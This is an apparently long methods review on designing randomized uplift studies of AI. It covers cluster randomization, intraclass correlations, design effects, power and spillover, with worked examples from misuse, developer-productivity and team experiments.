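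The table gives average quality in standard deviations above people who worked alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Pairs | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

AI clearly helped individuals. The gain for pairs was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.24). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.39, so the true gain for pairs could be zero or as large as the gain for individuals. The researchers suggest that about 40% of the individual gain came from help that pairs also benefit from, and about 60% from AI replacing part of what a colleague would contribute. They describe this split as indicative, and the interval is wide enough that the true split could be very different.

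The design identifies the effect of AI on a person working alone and the overall effect on a pair when both members have it. It cannot identify direct or indirect effects, because no pair had AI for only one member and each pair submitted one proposal. The design also allows a comparison of individuals with AI to pairs without it. The individuals did as well as the pairs, so AI may be able to replace a second person on this kind of task. This matters for misuse, and an uplift study with the same design could test whether an attacker with AI still needs an accomplice.

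The researchers also took steps to keep the arms from affecting each other. They didn't tell participants there were several conditions, and they rewarded the best proposals within each condition, so people without AI did not have to compete against people with it. When someone failed to attend, their partner worked alone instead. People working alone had also been at the company longer, about 12 years on average compared with 10 for people in pairs. This could affect comparisons between individuals and pairs much more than comparisons between AI and no AI.

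*Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong, 2024) came closer to varying access within teams. It randomly assigned 122 teams of three to five people to have no AI, one shared ChatGPT account or one account per member. The teams wrote career articles for students and a digital strategy for a retail chain, and judges rated each product out of ten. Quality averaged 5.59 without AI, 5.99 with a shared account and 5.97 with one account per member. The plausible range for the difference between the two AI groups ran from 0.30 points in favour of a shared account to 0.17 in favour of one per member. Extra accounts therefore added much less than the first one, if they added anything.

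In the invented table, by contrast, the overall effect tripled when access went from one member to all three. If uplift tasks resemble the writing tasks of Li and colleagues, limiting a malicious group to one account would barely reduce what the group could do. That conclusion may not extend to laboratory work, where people at different benches need answers at the same time. The experiment also provides little evidence about how much help would leak to a control participant on a mixed team, because its teams shared an account, whereas the rules for a mixed team forbid control participants to benefit from a teammate's AI.

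A newer experiment suggests that the timing of AI access matters as well as the number of users. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 148 three-person teams to five schedules of AI access during a 40-minute product-design task. Some teams had AI for 15 minutes while collecting ideas, and others for 15 minutes while choosing among them. Experts rated the early group's proposals 0.36 points higher for creativity, and the late group did no detectably better than teams without AI. An exposure mapping that recorded only the number of AI users would put the early and late teams in the same category.

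The late teams also show how AI help can enter joint work unnoticed. The model's replies went only to the member who asked, and some ended up in the team's submission without appearing in the team chat. Researchers who searched the chat for signs of spillover would have missed those replies.

Some experiments replace a teammate with AI instead of adding AI to an existing team. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one by Ju and Aral in which people designed advertisements with either another person or an AI system. The human–AI teams produced 60% to 73% more ads, but that difference combines the effects of gaining an AI system and losing a human colleague.

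Estimating an indirect effect requires randomly giving AI to one member of a team and scoring the others separately, which none of these experiments did. Two-stage designs can estimate indirect effects by randomizing how many people in each group have AI and then which ones. The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial is a partial substitute because Dillon and colleagues estimated the effect of a licence separately for workers with many licensed coworkers and workers with few. Each worker's own licence was random, so both estimates are unbiased. But the number of licensed coworkers was not random, so any difference between the estimates could come from the kind of team rather than from how many people had Copilot.

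### Averaging over participants or over clusters

Two studies can estimate the same effect but report different numbers because they average it differently. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the participant-average effect, which gives every person equal weight, from the cluster-average effect, which gives every cluster equal weight.

Suppose AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points in a laboratory with 25 participants and by 40 points in one with 5, perhaps because the small laboratory has no specialist to ask. The participant-average effect is (25 × 10 + 5 × 40) ÷ 30 = 15 points. The cluster-average effect is (10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 25 points. A developer that strengthens its safeguards at 18 points would do so if it used the cluster average but not if it used the participant average.

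The two averages differ here because the effect of AI depends on the size of the laboratory, an example of informative cluster size. If large laboratories had higher success rates but AI raised success by the same number of percentage points in every laboratory, the two averages of the percentage-point difference would be equal. The averages could still differ for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success in the two arms. In the running example, every laboratory has 15 participants and every team has three, so the averages are equal unless people drop out unevenly.

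Kahan and colleagues recommend choosing the average that fits the question. For a hospital programme meant to reduce deaths, they favour the participant average because it measures the benefit to patients. If a programme aims to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average over doctors may also be of interest. By the same reasoning, a misuse study in which each team represents a possible group of attackers should weight teams equally. Laboratories are usually only where the participants came from, so there is little reason to give someone from a small laboratory more weight.

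Standard software does not always estimate the chosen effect. Kahan and colleagues show that mixed-effects models, a common type of regression, weight clusters by both their size and how alike their members are. When cluster size is informative, the resulting estimate matches neither the average effect across participants nor the average across clusters, and recruiting more clusters does not correct the discrepancy.

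AI can also change cluster size. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, teams with late access to AI submitted 73% more proposals than teams without it. An average over proposals gives more weight to teams that submit more, so the treatment can change each team's weight.

A full description of the estimand also includes the population, what each arm receives, the outcome, how the researchers will compare it between arms, and how they will handle participants who break the rules. For the running example, it could read: "The effect is the percentage of novices in university laboratories who would complete the task within eight weeks if all three members of every team had the model and the internet, minus the percentage who would if nobody in the study had the model. The analysis weights teams equally and keeps rule-breakers in their assigned arm."

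## Calculating how much clustering reduces power

Assigning whole teams leaves the running example with 50 units instead of 150. Because teammates tend to score alike, this lowers the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. With 150 independent participants, the power to detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40% was about 78%. If teammates and labmates resemble each other as much as assumed below, assigning teams lowers power to about 56%, and assigning laboratories to roughly a third.

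### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

Scores vary for two reasons: some clusters do better than others, and people within a cluster differ. Let σ_b² be the variance between clusters and σ_w² the variance within them. The intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, is the share of the total that lies between clusters:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Suppose individual scores have a variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of 10 points. If 30 of that variance lies between teams and 70 within them, the ICC is 0.3. This is also the correlation between two teammates' scores. An ICC of 0 means teammates' scores are no more alike than those of people on different teams, and an ICC of 1 means everyone on a team gets the same score.

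The running example assumes an ICC of 0.3 within teams. A participant shares her laboratory with two teammates and 12 people from other teams, who should resemble her less than her teammates do. If her correlation with each of those 12 is about 0.07, her average correlation with all 14 is about 0.1, which is the ICC to use when whole laboratories are the units.

The cost of clustering follows from the variance of a cluster's average score. Take m people whose scores each have variance σ². Every pair has covariance ρσ², and the variance of their summed scores contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

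(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For m independent people, the variance of the mean would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Since everyone in the cluster is in the same arm, the same factor multiplies the variance of the difference between arms.

Teams of three with an ICC of 0.3 have a design effect of 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. Laboratories of 15 with an average ICC of 0.1 have a design effect of 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4. Dividing a sample of 150 by these design effects gives effective sample sizes of about 94 for teams and 62 for laboratories. Clustering by laboratory reduces power more, even though the ICC is lower, because each person shares a cluster with 14 others instead of two.

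Clusters of unequal size cost a little more again. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a version of the design effect that needs only the average cluster size, m̄, and the coefficient of variation, CV, which is the standard deviation of cluster sizes divided by their average:

1 + [(CV² + 1)m̄ − 1]ρ

If five of the laboratories had 9 participants and the other five had 21, the average would still be 15 and the CV would be 0.4. With the same ICC, the design effect would rise from 2.4 to 2.64 and the effective sample size would fall to about 57. This version of the formula is conservative because it overstates the sample that most analyses of individual scores need. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests the cruder precaution of putting the largest cluster size into the ordinary formula.

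### Minimum detectable effects

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the standard error of the estimate by a number that depends on the significance level, the power and the number of units. With two equal arms, N participants in total and effects measured in standard deviations of individual scores, the standard error is 2√(design effect / N).

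With hundreds of units, the multiplier is about 2.80 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. It is larger with few units, because researchers have to use the units in the experiment to estimate how much units vary, and an estimate from ten laboratories is imprecise. The multipliers below come from the t-distribution, which accounts for this imprecision.

| Units assigned | Standard error | Multiplier | Minimum detectable effect | Sample needed to detect 0.4 |
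|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 independent people | 0.163 | 2.82 | 0.46 | 200 people |
| 50 teams | 0.207 | 2.86 | 0.59 | 324 people in 108 teams |
| 10 laboratories | 0.253 | 3.19 | 0.81 | 510 people in 34 laboratories |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.46 means that a typical AI user outscores about 68% of the control arm. For effects of 0.59 and 0.81, the shares are about 72% and 79%. A designer who used 2.80 for the laboratories would get 0.71 instead of 0.81 and overestimate the trial's sensitivity. The first row assumes that no help leaks to the control arm. Designers have to weigh the loss of power in the other rows against the dilution of the effect that assigning whole groups prevents.

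Two papers recommend stricter standards for uplift studies than 80% power at the 5% significance level. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that a study of harmful uplift should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That would raise the minimum detectable effect from 0.59 to 0.76 for teams and from 0.81 to 1.05 for laboratories. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* focuses more on false alarms and recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. At 80% power, the minimum detectable effect would then be 0.78 for teams and 1.19 for laboratories. For misuse studies, the higher power matters more than the stricter significance level.

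*Principles and Guidelines* also advises planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when a field has no benchmarks. Neither the three designs nor a typical uplift study could reliably detect an effect that small. With 110 participants, the median study size in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.54 standard deviations if people are independent and about 0.70 if they work in teams of three with an ICC of 0.3. Yet the practitioners' concerns were mainly about defining, identifying and generalizing effects, so Paskov and colleagues left statistical estimation out of their classification.

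### Adding people or adding clusters

When a trial looks too small, the cheapest remedy is usually to recruit more people from laboratories that have already agreed to take part, but this adds less power than the extra headcount suggests. Recruiting more people averages out individual differences within a laboratory, but anything they all share, such as a good supervisor or an unreliable incubator, still affects the laboratory's average no matter how many are recruited.

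A cluster of m people provides as much information as m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent people, and this number approaches 1/ρ as m grows. With an ICC of 0.1, no cluster can provide more information than ten independent people. The limit is somewhat higher in the running example because people added to a laboratory would form new teams, so a growing share of the pairs in the laboratory would have the lower correlation of 0.07. The table accounts for this.

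| Laboratories | People in each | Total people | Effective sample size | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 150 | 62 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 88 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 111 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 15 | 300 | 125 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 15 | 600 | 250 | 0.36 |

Even with an unlimited number of people in each of the ten laboratories, the minimum detectable effect would be 0.52. Twenty laboratories of 15 people each, 300 in total, have a minimum detectable effect almost as small. A designer who needs to detect an effect of 0.4 therefore needs more than ten laboratories. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005) warn about this problem in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, noting that 80% power may be impossible to reach with few clusters.

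Clusters are slow to recruit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a trial that assigned AI teaching tools by course instead of by student, for ethical and instructional reasons. The trial enrolled 15, 20 and 15 classes from newly randomized courses in its three entry cohorts, so reaching 50 took three terms and many institutions. Few developers could wait three terms before releasing a model.

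### What happens when the analysis ignores clustering

Suppose researchers assign laboratories but analyse the 150 scores as if they were independent. They calculate a standard error of 0.163, but the real one is 0.253, which is larger by a factor of √2.4, or 1.55. They treat a difference as significant when it exceeds about 1.96 of their calculated standard errors, which equals only 1.27 real standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference that large about 21% of the time, so the false-positive rate is about 21% instead of 5%. If they assign teams, ignoring clustering raises the rate to about 12%.

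Ignoring clustering can produce a false positive, which in a misuse study means restricting a model that gives no real uplift. It can also make a dangerous model look safe, because it makes the confidence interval too narrow. Suppose the trial of ten laboratories finds an effect of 0.10, and the developer would strengthen its safeguards if the effect reached 0.50. The interval that ignores clustering has an upper limit of about 0.42, which seems to rule out an effect of 0.50, but the correct upper limit is about 0.68.

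According to *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials* (Kahan and Morris, 2013), an analysis has to account for clustering when people in the same cluster have similar outcomes and also tend to be in the same arm. If researchers assign people individually, without regard to team, teammates still have similar outcomes but are no more likely than strangers to share an arm. An ordinary test therefore keeps its false-positive rate close to 5%, as long as help does not spread between teammates.

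Published trials often handle clustering incorrectly. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* examined 99 trials and judged 64 to be at risk of too many false positives. Fourteen of these reported no adjustment for clustering. The other 50 had fewer than 40 clusters and reported no correction for the small number, although standard adjustments become unreliable when there are few clusters.

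### One product per team

Some studies give each team a single score, for example for a joint protocol, so the sample size is the number of teams. If researchers copy each team's score onto all three members, the ICC is 1, the design effect is 3 and the effective sample size is still 50. Treating the 150 copied scores as independent would give a false-positive rate of about 26%.

Huang and colleagues recruited 450 students for their experiment on the timing of AI access, but they based their power calculation on 150 teams, 30 in each of five conditions. They calculated that this would give them 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations between two conditions. Four experts rated every proposal, which makes each team's score less noisy but does not increase the number of teams.

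The estimated difference between early and late access, the main comparison, was 0.62 standard deviations (p = 0.018), which is below the minimum detectable effect. A study can detect effects smaller than this minimum, but it does so less than 80% of the time. When the true effect is well below the minimum, only unusually large estimates reach significance, so significant estimates tend to exaggerate the true effect.

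Effects on joint products are also measured in standard deviations of team scores, not individual scores. With 50 teams, the minimum detectable effect is 0.81 of these standard deviations. When the ICC is 0.3, the standard deviation of an average of three individual scores is 0.73 times that of a single score, so 0.81 on the team scale corresponds to the 0.59 individual standard deviations in the earlier table. Reviewers comparing studies should check which standard deviation each one used.

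### Groups formed after randomization

Clusters can also appear after assignment. Suppose researchers assign 150 people individually, put the 75 AI users into 25 teams of three and leave the 75 control participants to work alone. Statisticians call this design partially nested because only one arm has clusters. Teammates' outcomes become correlated once they start working together, and teammates are all in the same arm. With an ICC of 0.3 among teammates, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.53, between the figures for independent people and for teams. The comparison would also mix the effect of AI with the effect of having teammates.

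The advertising experiment by Ju and Aral, which paired people with either an AI system or another person, had this structure. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports that 1,258 people worked with an AI system and 976 worked in human pairs, so the AI arm had 1,258 separate units and the human arm only about 490. In 83 of the human sessions, or 14%, one partner did not finish, and the researchers excluded the whole session. An AI partner doesn't drop out, so this exclusion removed people only from the human arm, perhaps leaving the more persistent pairs.

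The worst case is an arm that works as a single group. *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment* explains that researchers then cannot measure how much results would vary from group to group, so they have no valid test of the effect. An uplift study comes close to this if it puts all its AI users in one room and all its controls in another.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes an arrangement of this kind. Participants worked independently, but the two arms had separate spaces and each arm was split between a morning and an afternoon session, making four groups of about 38 people. If the rooms were well matched, the ICC within these groups would be close to zero and the ordinary analysis would be sound. But in groups this large, even an ICC of 0.02 would give a design effect of about 1.7. Separate rooms are still a sensible way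 to stop help from spreading, and rotating the arms between rooms would reduce the risk that a good or bad room favours one arm.

### Rare successes

Misuse studies often measure whether participants complete a whole task, which few novices may manage. In the novice biology trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish the three core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would have given 90% power with a one-sided test. In fact, 5 of 76 people in the internet arm (6.6%) and 4 of 77 in the AI arm (5.2%) succeeded. With success that rare, the researchers calculated about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling.

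The researchers had based their plan on expert advice and a pilot. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power in a two-sided test would take about 320 independent people per arm, or about 510 people per arm with a design effect of 1.6.

Clustering is especially hard to judge when successes are this rare. If an arm has five successes and three of them are teammates who followed the same plan, only three of the successes are independent. A designer also can't just borrow an ICC from a study of test scores. For a success rate p and an ICC of ρ, the variance between clusters is ρp(1 − p). With a 5% success rate and an ICC of 0.1, laboratories' underlying rates would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Since rates can't fall below zero, most laboratories would have almost no chance of a success and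 a few would have a good chance. If that seems implausible, the assumed ICC is probably too high.

Recording partial progress gets more information from each participant. In the novice biology trial, the AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This suggests an effect that the count of nine complete successes could not show, although participants can get further in a protocol without finishing it.

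### Published ICCs

The assumed values of 0.3 and 0.1 need support from real data, and the easiest figures to find come from schools and medicine. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that ICCs vary widely, with most between 0 and 0.20. In primary care, where the cluster is usually a doctor's practice, they tend to be lower. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* found a median of 0.01 in 17 trials and cites an earlier set of 145 ICCs with a median of 0.045 and a maximum of 0.28.

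Members of a work team or research group plan together and copy each other's methods, so their outcomes could easily be more alike than those of patients at the same practice, who may never meet, or classmates, who usually sit exams alone. The running example therefore uses an intracluster correlation of 0.3 for teams, which is above the usual range for education. The value of 0.1 for laboratories is in the middle of that range, but it's a guess. Shared training would raise it, and a task that was new to everyone might lower it.

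Uplift studies have so far offered little to replace these guesses. The main text of the novice biology trial reports no ICC for people who shared a room or session. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 novices, some of whom answered many questions over two months. Each person is a cluster because answers from one person resemble each other. The researchers included a separate term for each participant when they compared written responses, but their main text doesn't report an ICC either. A designer could request the data from such studies and calculate an ICC. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that future trials with clustered designs publish their ICCs.

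Huang and colleagues report an ICC of 0.44, but it measures how well their expert raters agreed, so using it in the design-effect formula would be a mistake. The formula needs the correlation between teammates, which makes a study less precise when it is high, whereas high agreement between raters makes a study more precise. It would also be a mistake to use the 0.40 from the sample-size calculation for the novice biology trial, which is an assumed correlation between one person's success on two tasks.

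### Planning with an uncertain ICC

Most pilot studies are far too small to give a reliable ICC. Simpson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial*, reviewed 170 pilots and found a median of four clusters per arm, whether or not the pilot's researchers intended to estimate an ICC. They note that ICC estimates from pilots are often too imprecise to be informative, and that a pilot should not be the only source for the ICC used in the main trial.

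A pilot of that size in the running example would have eight laboratories of 15 people. If the true ICC were 0.1, about 10% of such pilots would estimate it at zero or less, and about 2% would estimate it above 0.28. An ICC of zero gives a design effect of 1, and an ICC of 0.28 gives one of almost 5. A designer would plan a trial far too small if they believed the low estimate, and might give up on a feasible trial if they believed the high one. The pilot would also use up nearly as many laboratories as the ten in the main trial.

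*A pilot cluster randomised trial*, which studied communication in secure mental health units, calculated an ICC from its own data because the units were unusual and comparable values were not available. Uplift researchers may also lack comparable values. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* describes how researchers can instead ask experts how alike they expect people in a cluster to be, then build the answers into a statistical model of the ICC. Laboratory heads probably know something about how much their trainees differ from those in neighbouring laboratories, though the novice biology trial showed that expert expectations can be well off.

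A pilot can still show whether the task is far too hard or too easy, but it will not estimate success rates precisely either. According to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, a pilot with ten clusters of about 50 people and an ICC near 0.10 might only narrow a proportion to between 30% and 70%.

Given this uncertainty, a designer should calculate the minimum detectable effect for a range of ICCs and publish all of them before the trial starts.

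| Units assigned | Low ICC | Middle ICC | High ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 teams of three | 0.51 (ICC 0.1) | 0.59 (ICC 0.3) | 0.66 (ICC 0.5) |
| 10 laboratories of 15 | 0.68 (ICC 0.05) | 0.81 (ICC 0.1) | 1.02 (ICC 0.2) |

A wrong guess about the ICC matters much less for teams than for laboratories. Raising the team ICC from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the minimum detectable effect by 0.15, while raising the laboratory ICC from 0.05 to 0.2 increases it by 0.34, because the formula multiplies the ICC by 2 for teams and by 14 for laboratories. If a developer would change its safeguards for an effect of 0.7, 50 teams would be enough at any ICC in the team range. Ten laboratories would be enough only at the low end of the laboratory range, and the developer couldn't reliably know beforehand whether the ICC was that low.

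## Choosing whether to randomize tasks, people, teams or sites

A designer has to judge whether a larger unit prevents enough spillover to justify the lost power. This table compares the four units and gives the minimum detectable effects for the running example in standard deviations.

| Unit | Spillover it prevents | Spillover it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of the same person | None | Carry-over between that person's tasks, and all sharing between people | Everyone must do some tasks without AI |
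| People | Carry-over between tasks | Sharing with teammates and others in the laboratory | Differences between people add noise (minimum detectable effect 0.46) |
| Teams | Sharing between teammates | Sharing between teams in the same laboratory | 50 units instead of 150 (0.59) |
| Sites, such as laboratories | Sharing within the laboratory | Contact between laboratories | Only ten units (0.81) |

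The unit of randomization also affects how much participants notice that others have AI and they don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people who know they lack AI may become discouraged, which inflates the measured uplift, or try harder to prove they can manage, which shrinks it. Someone whose teammate uses a chatbot beside her will notice the difference every day, while people in a laboratory where nobody has AI have less reason to think about it.

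### Tasks within a person

The best-known trial to randomize tasks comes from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, although the developers had forecast that it would make them 24% shorter.

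Randomizing tasks gets a lot of information from a few people. A fast developer is fast in both arms, so differences in skill largely cancel out. Randomizing the 16 developers instead would have compared eight people with eight others, and one unusually quick person could have shifted the result. Clustering is also less of a problem in the analysis, because each developer's tasks are spread over both arms. Becker and colleagues got similar confidence intervals when they allowed for clustering by developer, and somewhat wider ones when they resampled developers as well as tasks.

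The weakness of this design is that people remember what they did on earlier tasks. One developer reported that the AI tool had found a helper function he hadn't known about in his own project. He could then use that function to finish a later task more quickly without AI. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes for someone who has never used AI, and AI would cut that to 80. If lessons from earlier AI tasks bring the time without AI down to 95 minutes, the measured saving is 15 minutes instead of 20, so spillover between one person's own tasks has diluted the effect by a quarter.

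Carry-over can also inflate the measured saving. Becker and colleagues note that developers' unaided skills may fade as they use AI more. If tasks without AI then took 105 minutes, the measured saving would be 25 minutes, but part of it would reflect lost skill rather than help from the tool.

The order of tasks also matters, because the developers chose it after learning which tasks allowed AI. If they did the tasks without AI while they were fresh and the AI tasks in the evening, AI would look slower than it is. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers could not rule it out. They found a similar slowdown when they excluded up to the first eight AI tasks from each developer. This is evidence against the developers being slow because they were still learning the tool, but it doesn't show whether what they learned also helped them on the tasks without AI.

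Participants using AI on tasks where it was not allowed was a smaller problem. The researchers found three cases in 54 labelled screen recordings of those tasks, and at least one seemed accidental.

### What METR changed

METR started a second trial of the same design in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

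At least one participant in the first trial had already held back tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, the participant reported not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Because developers held these tasks back before the coin flip, the comparison was still fair for the tasks they submitted. But the result leaves out the work for which AI may help most. Dropping a task after the coin flip is more damaging, because it makes the two arms different. In the first trial, the unfinished tasks were roughly balanced, with seven in the arm without AI and six in the other. In the second, some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of them.

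The second trial estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the true savings were probably larger, and listed several alternative designs for future work. One is to randomize developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects it to worsen the refusals and lower statistical power. Other options include running shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and giving everyone the same task.

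METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant was randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

This design has no carry-over between tasks because each person has one task and one model. Nobody has to work without AI, which should make refusals rarer. However, the pilot measures the gain from a newer model over an older one. That suits a developer deciding whether to release the newer model, but it can't show how much AI helps compared with no AI. A fixed task also makes sharing between people more harmful, because one participant's trick will speed up everyone else's script.

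Randomizing tasks would be difficult in most misuse studies because participants retain what they learn from AI. Someone who learns sterile technique from a chatbot in the first week of a laboratory study will still know it when they do a task without AI in the second.

### When clusters need fewer people

A designer who has decided against randomizing tasks still has to choose between randomizing people and randomizing groups. In 2001 David Torgerson argued in the *BMJ* that medical researchers were too quick to randomize groups when they feared contamination. Contamination dilutes the measured effect, which reduces power, but clustering also reduces power, and recruiting more people to an individually randomized trial can make up for the power lost to dilution.

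The two costs are easy to compare. Let N be the number of people needed when nobody shares anything and researchers assign people individually. The sample a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the sample. Dilution shrinks the effect from T to (1 − s)T, and the individually randomized trial then needs N / (1 − s)² people. A cluster-randomized trial that stops all the sharing keeps the full effect but needs N times the design effect. It therefore needs fewer people only if

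s > 1 − 1/√(design effect)

In the running example, the design effect is 1.6 for teams and 2.4 for laboratories, so the thresholds are about 21% and 35%. If a quarter of the benefit leaks to the control group, detecting a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 356 people with individual assignment, 324 with team assignment and 510 with laboratory assignment.

Both thresholds are somewhat low. The formula ignores the extra uncertainty from having few units, and allowing for it raises the threshold from 35% to about 43% when there are only ten laboratories. Researchers who assign people individually can also balance the arms within each laboratory, which cancels out differences between laboratories. Compared with that design, randomizing laboratories breaks even at about 39% dilution, before allowing for their small number.

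The formula also assumes that randomizing the larger unit stops all sharing, which is doubtful for teams in the same laboratory. A designer can allow for the remaining sharing by giving each type of unit its own dilution, s, and dividing its design effect by (1 − s)². This table uses invented values of s and a true effect of 20 percentage points.

| Unit | Dilution that remains | Design effect | Sample needed, as a multiple of N | Measured effect |
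|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 12 points |
| Teams | 10% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 18 points |
| Laboratories | 0% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 20 points |

Randomizing teams requires the smallest sample here because it prevents most of the sharing with a moderate loss of precision. Randomizing laboratories requires a larger sample, but it is the only option that gives a correct estimate of the effect.

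### Why power is not enough

Torgerson's argument is limited because recruiting more people restores the chance of detecting an effect of AI but leaves the estimate too low, as the last column of the table shows.

Suppose a fifth of the benefit leaks to the control arm, which is just below the threshold for assigning teams, so the rule favours assigning individuals. AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, but leaked help raises the control arm's rate to 24%, so the trial measures an effect of 16 points on average instead of 20. With 150 people, a typical confidence interval would run from about 1 to 31 points and include the true effect. With 10,000 people, it would run from about 14.2 to 17.8 points and exclude the true effect. A developer that would strengthen its safeguards for an effect of at least 18 points would then be confident that it didn't need to.

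Torgerson's rule is reasonable if researchers only want to know whether AI helps at all, because dilution alone doesn't create an effect where none exists. It is a poor guide for a developer with a numerical threshold, especially one that hopes to show the effect is small.

A designer who wants to estimate the size of the effect can instead compare the bias from dilution with the extra noise from clustering, to see which design's estimate would usually be closer to the true effect. For a true effect of 0.8 standard deviations and 150 people, assigning teams gives a smaller typical error than assigning individuals once dilution exceeds about 16%, and assigning laboratories does so above about 24%. With ten times as many people and clusters, these thresholds fall to about 5% and 8%, because a larger trial reduces noise but not bias. The argument for assigning individuals is therefore strongest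 in small trials, where any estimate will be rough.

### Designs between the four units

Some designs get part of the protection of a large unit without its full cost.

One is to randomize teams within each laboratory, so that every laboratory has some teams with AI and some without. Good supervision or a bad incubator then affects both arms. In the running example each laboratory has five teams, so two or three of them would get AI. The minimum detectable effect would fall from 0.59 to about 0.56. The risk is that every control team now works near a team with AI. However, assigning the 50 teams without regard to laboratory would hardly be safer, since about 95% of control teams would still share a laboratory with at least one AI team. (Varying the proportion of AI users between laboratories as well, known as two-stage randomization, makes it possible to measure this sharing.)

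Researchers can also avoid the problem when they recruit. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested dispersed recruitment as one way to limit contact between the arms. At the extreme, researchers would recruit one person from each laboratory. No participant would have a labmate in the study, and the minimum detectable effect would be 0.46. But 150 laboratories would have to agree to take part, and the trial could not estimate what AI adds to an established team because participants would work alone or with strangers.

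A compromise is to recruit one team from each of 50 laboratories. Teammates can work together normally, and no other team in the study is close enough to copy from. The minimum detectable effect is 0.59, the same as for 50 teams from ten laboratories, so this design better limits spillover between teams without reducing statistical power. It takes more time and money, because the researchers have to negotiate with 50 laboratories and may need to check equipment in each.

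In a crossover design, each laboratory spends one period with AI and one without, in random order. Researchers compare each laboratory with itself, which removes lasting differences between laboratories. If laboratories' average scores in the two periods had a correlation of 0.5, the minimum detectable effect for ten laboratories would halve, from 0.81 to about 0.40. Every participant would have to complete two comparable tasks, which would double the length of an eight-week study.

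The crossover brings back the carry-over problem from METR's trial. Laboratories that start with AI keep some of what they learned after they lose access. Suppose they keep half of a 20-point gain. Their scores without AI are then 10 points too high, so they appear to gain only 10 points from AI. The laboratories that start without AI show the full 20, and averaging the two groups gives 15. A break between periods, which drug trials use to let the first drug leave the body, is unlikely to make people forget a useful method. Having every laboratory work without AI first would avoid carry-over, but then nobody could separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice.

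Staggered access handles this better. All laboratories start without AI, and researchers randomly choose when each one gets it. Nobody loses access, so nothing learned from AI carries over into a period without it. On any date, researchers can compare laboratories that have AI with those still waiting, which separates the effect of AI from the effect of practice. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release products in phases anyway, so such an experiment could be fairly cheap if the companies worked with academics.

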